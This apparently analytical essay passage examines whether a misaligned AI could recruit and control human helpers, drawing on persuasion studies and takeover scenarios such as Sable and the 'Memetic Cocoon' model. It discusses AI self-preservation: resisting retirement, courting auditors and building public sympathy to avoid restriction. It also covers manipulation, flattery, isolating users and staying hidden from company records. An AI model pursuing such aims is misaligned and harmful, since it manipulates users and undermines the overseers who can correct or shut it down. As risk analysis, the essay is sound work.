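These effects are large for such short conversations, but they are averages. An increase of 20 percentage points gives a campaign about 20 extra signatures from every 100 people, and it doesn't matter who signs. Suppose instead that a plan needs three particular people to act who otherwise wouldn't. If each has an independent 20% chance of being persuaded, the chance that all three act is less than 1%.

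The acts were also easy. Signing a petition takes a minute and breaks no law, and the researchers paid people to take part. In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, more than 60% of people said they had followed even high-stakes advice from a chatbot, but the advice was about their own health, work or relationships. Someone who will change jobs on a chatbot's advice may still refuse to take a risk for the chatbot's benefit.

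A system also couldn't rely on people's opinions to predict who would act. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between how far a version changed opinions and how many extra people signed (r = 0.05). In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, though it was among the most effective at changing minds.

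Results vary by country and subject too. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Compared with reading cards that argued the same case, talking to the AI made people more willing to sign a petition about public policy but did not clearly increase donations. On investments, it made people more willing to stake money but not to consult an adviser. On health supplements, it had no clear effect on either action they measured. When the researchers told the AI to use manipulative tactics, it used them in 30.3% of its replies about public policy, up from 8.8%, but the AI was no more effective there. An AI could not assume that a method that worked in one setting would work in another.

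Controlling when volunteers start and stop is even harder. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new decision to donate was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This decay is less of an obstacle for an AI that people talk to every day, because it could remind them. But none of these experiments tested whether people would wait for a signal or stop once they had begun, both of which Gandhi found harder to get from his followers than enthusiasm.

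### Watching, rewarding and punishing

An AI could ask all its helpers how things went, which no leader of strangers can do, but it would have to decide whether to believe them. Luettgau and colleagues faced the same difficulty. In their study, 75% of the people who asked an AI for advice said they had followed it, but so did almost 60% of those who had merely chatted with it about hobbies. People evidently use "followed" loosely, so the gap of about 16 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of asking for advice than the 75% figure. An AI would rarely have a control group to make this comparison.

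A misaligned AI could check some of its volunteers' claims against the news or other records, and it could see more if it had access to somebody's email or calendar. But the effects of many acts are slow or private. If a volunteer says he spoke to his manager and nothing changes, the AI may not know whether he lied, argued badly, or spoke to a manager who had already decided.

A misaligned AI could punish its volunteers only weakly. A chatbot can become cold or refuse to talk, which might hurt somebody who depends on it. But most people could start a new conversation or use another company's product, and an AI that threatened its users would give them a reason to complain.

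A misaligned AI might gain more influence over a person by becoming their main adviser than by punishing them. After five days, most groups in the relationship study had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice. One group, whose chatbot drew on a questionnaire they had filled in, remained about as willing to consult friends and experts. At the Chinese hospital, patients with access to the chatbot said they were less likely to follow their doctor's advice, though the survey was small. Consulting fewer people leaves fewer who can talk a person out of something. Shapiro found that isolation also distorts the judgement of underground cells, so an isolated helper might be loyal and still choose badly.

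### What the records change

The security-control trade-off still applies to an AI. Al-Qaeda's letters became evidence only when soldiers found them, but a chatbot's conversations usually pass through the computers of the company that runs it, so the organisation with the most power to stop the AI may hold a copy of every instruction. Users have copies too, and these can end up in court, as Jaswant Singh Chail's did. Companies store far more conversations than their staff could read, so a record may exist for a long time before anybody notices it.

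Investigators could learn more from an AI than from a captured courier. They could give the same conversation to another copy of the model and see whether it responded the same way. They could repeat this thousands of times with small changes, which would help them tell whether the original response reflected an aim or was an accident.

The more people an AI has to ask for help, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose a system needs ten helpers, and each person it asks has a 1% chance of reporting the request. If 5% of people agree, it has to ask about 200, and the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. If half agree, it needs to ask only 20, and the chance falls to 18%. Persuasive skill would therefore help an AI stay hidden as well as recruit. But this calculation leaves out the company's own records, which could expose the system even if every helper stayed loyal.

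Discovery would also have different consequences for an AI than for a human leader. When police arrest a movement's leader, other people can continue the work. If a company finds that a model on its servers has been recruiting, it can withdraw every copy it runs at once. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o this way despite the protests. One impatient helper could trigger a withdrawal or lead legislators to restrict similar systems. The helpers might carry on afterwards, since no one can call off a leaderless movement, but the system that recruited them would not be there to benefit.

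### Who would be leading whom?

Companies train chatbots partly on what users like, which includes being agreed with. Stanford University (2026) describes research in which AI models endorsed problematic behaviour in 47% of their responses to harmful prompts. Daniel Khashabi, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Fortune (2026) that models flatter users more when users are more emphatic.

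This is almost the reverse of what a leader needs, because the followers who most need correcting are likely to be emphatic, and a flattering AI would correct them least. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion, so flattery may help an AI win people over. But an AI that had gained a follower by agreeing with him could find it hard to disagree with him later.

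An AI's copies may not agree with one another either. Copies of one model start out identical, so they come closer to Louis Beam's like-minded cells than any group of people does. But each copy gets its account of the world from a different user, so unless the copies can share what they learn, one might encourage a protest while another discourages it.

Different versions of a model could also have different aims, because each round of training may change them. The #keep4o campaigners were loyal to one model and objected to its successor. Other companies' systems might be hostile, since a system with different aims could gain more by exposing a rival's recruiting than by joining in.

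A hidden AI would also lose the one tool that human leaders keep after a volunteer goes wrong, which is publicly disowning the act. Zawahiri could have announced that an attack was not al-Qaeda's, whereas an AI couldn't do the same without admitting that it has helpers. It could condemn the act in its conversations, but companies train their chatbots to condemn violence anyway, so its other helpers couldn't tell whether it had changed its position.

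### Human helpers in takeover scenarios

Writers on AI risk have described, in arguments and stories, how an AI more capable than the ones in the experiments might use people to gain power. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped describe the unilateralist's curse, included manipulating people among the "superpowers" of a vastly more intelligent AI, along with hacking, strategy and making money. Experiments with GPT-4o show that the persuasive ability of today's AI doesn't amount to control, but they can't refute a claim about such a system.

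In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable. SuperSummary's summary of the book describes a central copy that escapes monitoring and coordinates all the others. Sable can build files on everyone and decide how to manipulate them once the public is using a version of it. Its copies quietly gather resources and befriend people. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, says that the story is not a prediction and that the future could go many other ways.

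The central copy matters to this story because it removes the problem of copies that disagree. Sable faces a version of that problem itself, since it finds that further training would change its goals. Its files and friendships would help it choose and inform people, but they would do less to make anyone reliable, unless Sable were much better at getting people to do the specific things it wants than the systems researchers have tested.

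One critical response, "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is on the reading list for 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* The complaint in its title has some force here, because a storyteller can give the AI whatever skill the plot requires. But the part about human helpers is easier to test than most other parts. Researchers could measure how often an AI gets people to carry out a harmless task on a set day, and whether newer models do better.

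The online essay *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* imagines an AI that can influence beliefs on a large scale but can't seize physical infrastructure without too great a risk of being shut down. It argues that the AI would first build a broad movement of people who didn't want to lose the AI, and pursue its real aims later. Followers would range from true believers to opportunists, and the AI would give different groups different reasons to support it.

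The essay describes its argument as very uncertain. It acknowledges that the argument requires a long period in which AI is good at persuasion but not much more powerful, and probably a single dominant system. It also addresses the objection that building a movement could be as risky as seizing power. Its answer is that people notice open threats more readily than gradual changes in belief.

That reply covers the AI's own messages better than its followers' behaviour. According to the essay, opponents could discredit a movement made up only of fanatics, and the AI could avoid this by recruiting more widely. But in a large movement, a few people will want to go much further than the rest. 15-M lost support it had built over five years because of the Barcelona riots, which it had not planned. An AI whose safety depended on public sympathy would have to restrain its boldest supporters, and human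 leaders have found that very difficult.

### Which aims need precision?

How much this matters depends on what the AI wants. Islamic State could tolerate badly aimed volunteers because almost any victim served its purpose, and an AI might have equally broad aims.

| Illustrative aim | What the AI needs from people | How weak control affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one decision to retire it | A particular person acts on a particular day | Failure is likely, and an attempt may expose the system |
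| Make the public less willing to restrict AI | Many people shift slightly in one direction | Most errors average out, but one violent supporter could undo the gain |
| Cause disorder | Almost anybody does almost anything | Weak control hardly matters |

The hospital experiment is the best evidence that an AI can produce a broad shift. Its chatbot recommended tests freely but usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines, probably because developers want to avoid legal liability. Patients brought this slant to their appointments, and doctors ordered more tests and prescribed less. The chatbot had this effect without selecting patients or giving anyone a mission. The effect on doctors ended with the experiment and did not spread to their other patients. In the following months, the fall in prescriptions faded, but patients who had been offered the chatbot continued to have more tests,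 by 1.6 percentage points. A shift of this kind may therefore partly outlast people's use of the system.

If a misaligned AI's aim depends on one decision, its most likely targets are people who already work with it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such a system could try to persuade the people who audit it. It would reach them easily because their job requires them to listen to it. But they would expect deception, unlike the participants in the trust experiments, and could compare its claims with other evidence.

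Disorder is the goal that requires the least control over volunteers, but it would suit few AI systems. A system that wants to keep running depends on electricity, data centres, a company with customers and a public that tolerates it. Violence in its name, or violence that investigators traced to its conversations, would put all of these at risk. Only an AI that didn't mind being shut down, or no longer needed human society, could care as little about its volunteers' choices as Islamic State did.

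An AI with capable software agents might avoid most of these difficulties by using very few people. It could give each agent an exact task and inspect the result, and an agent has no job or family to pull it away. If the AI had money, it could also hire people, who would risk losing their pay if they disobeyed. It would still need human help for tasks that require a particular person's legal authority or physical access. A large audience is least useful for those tasks, because nobody else in it can do them.
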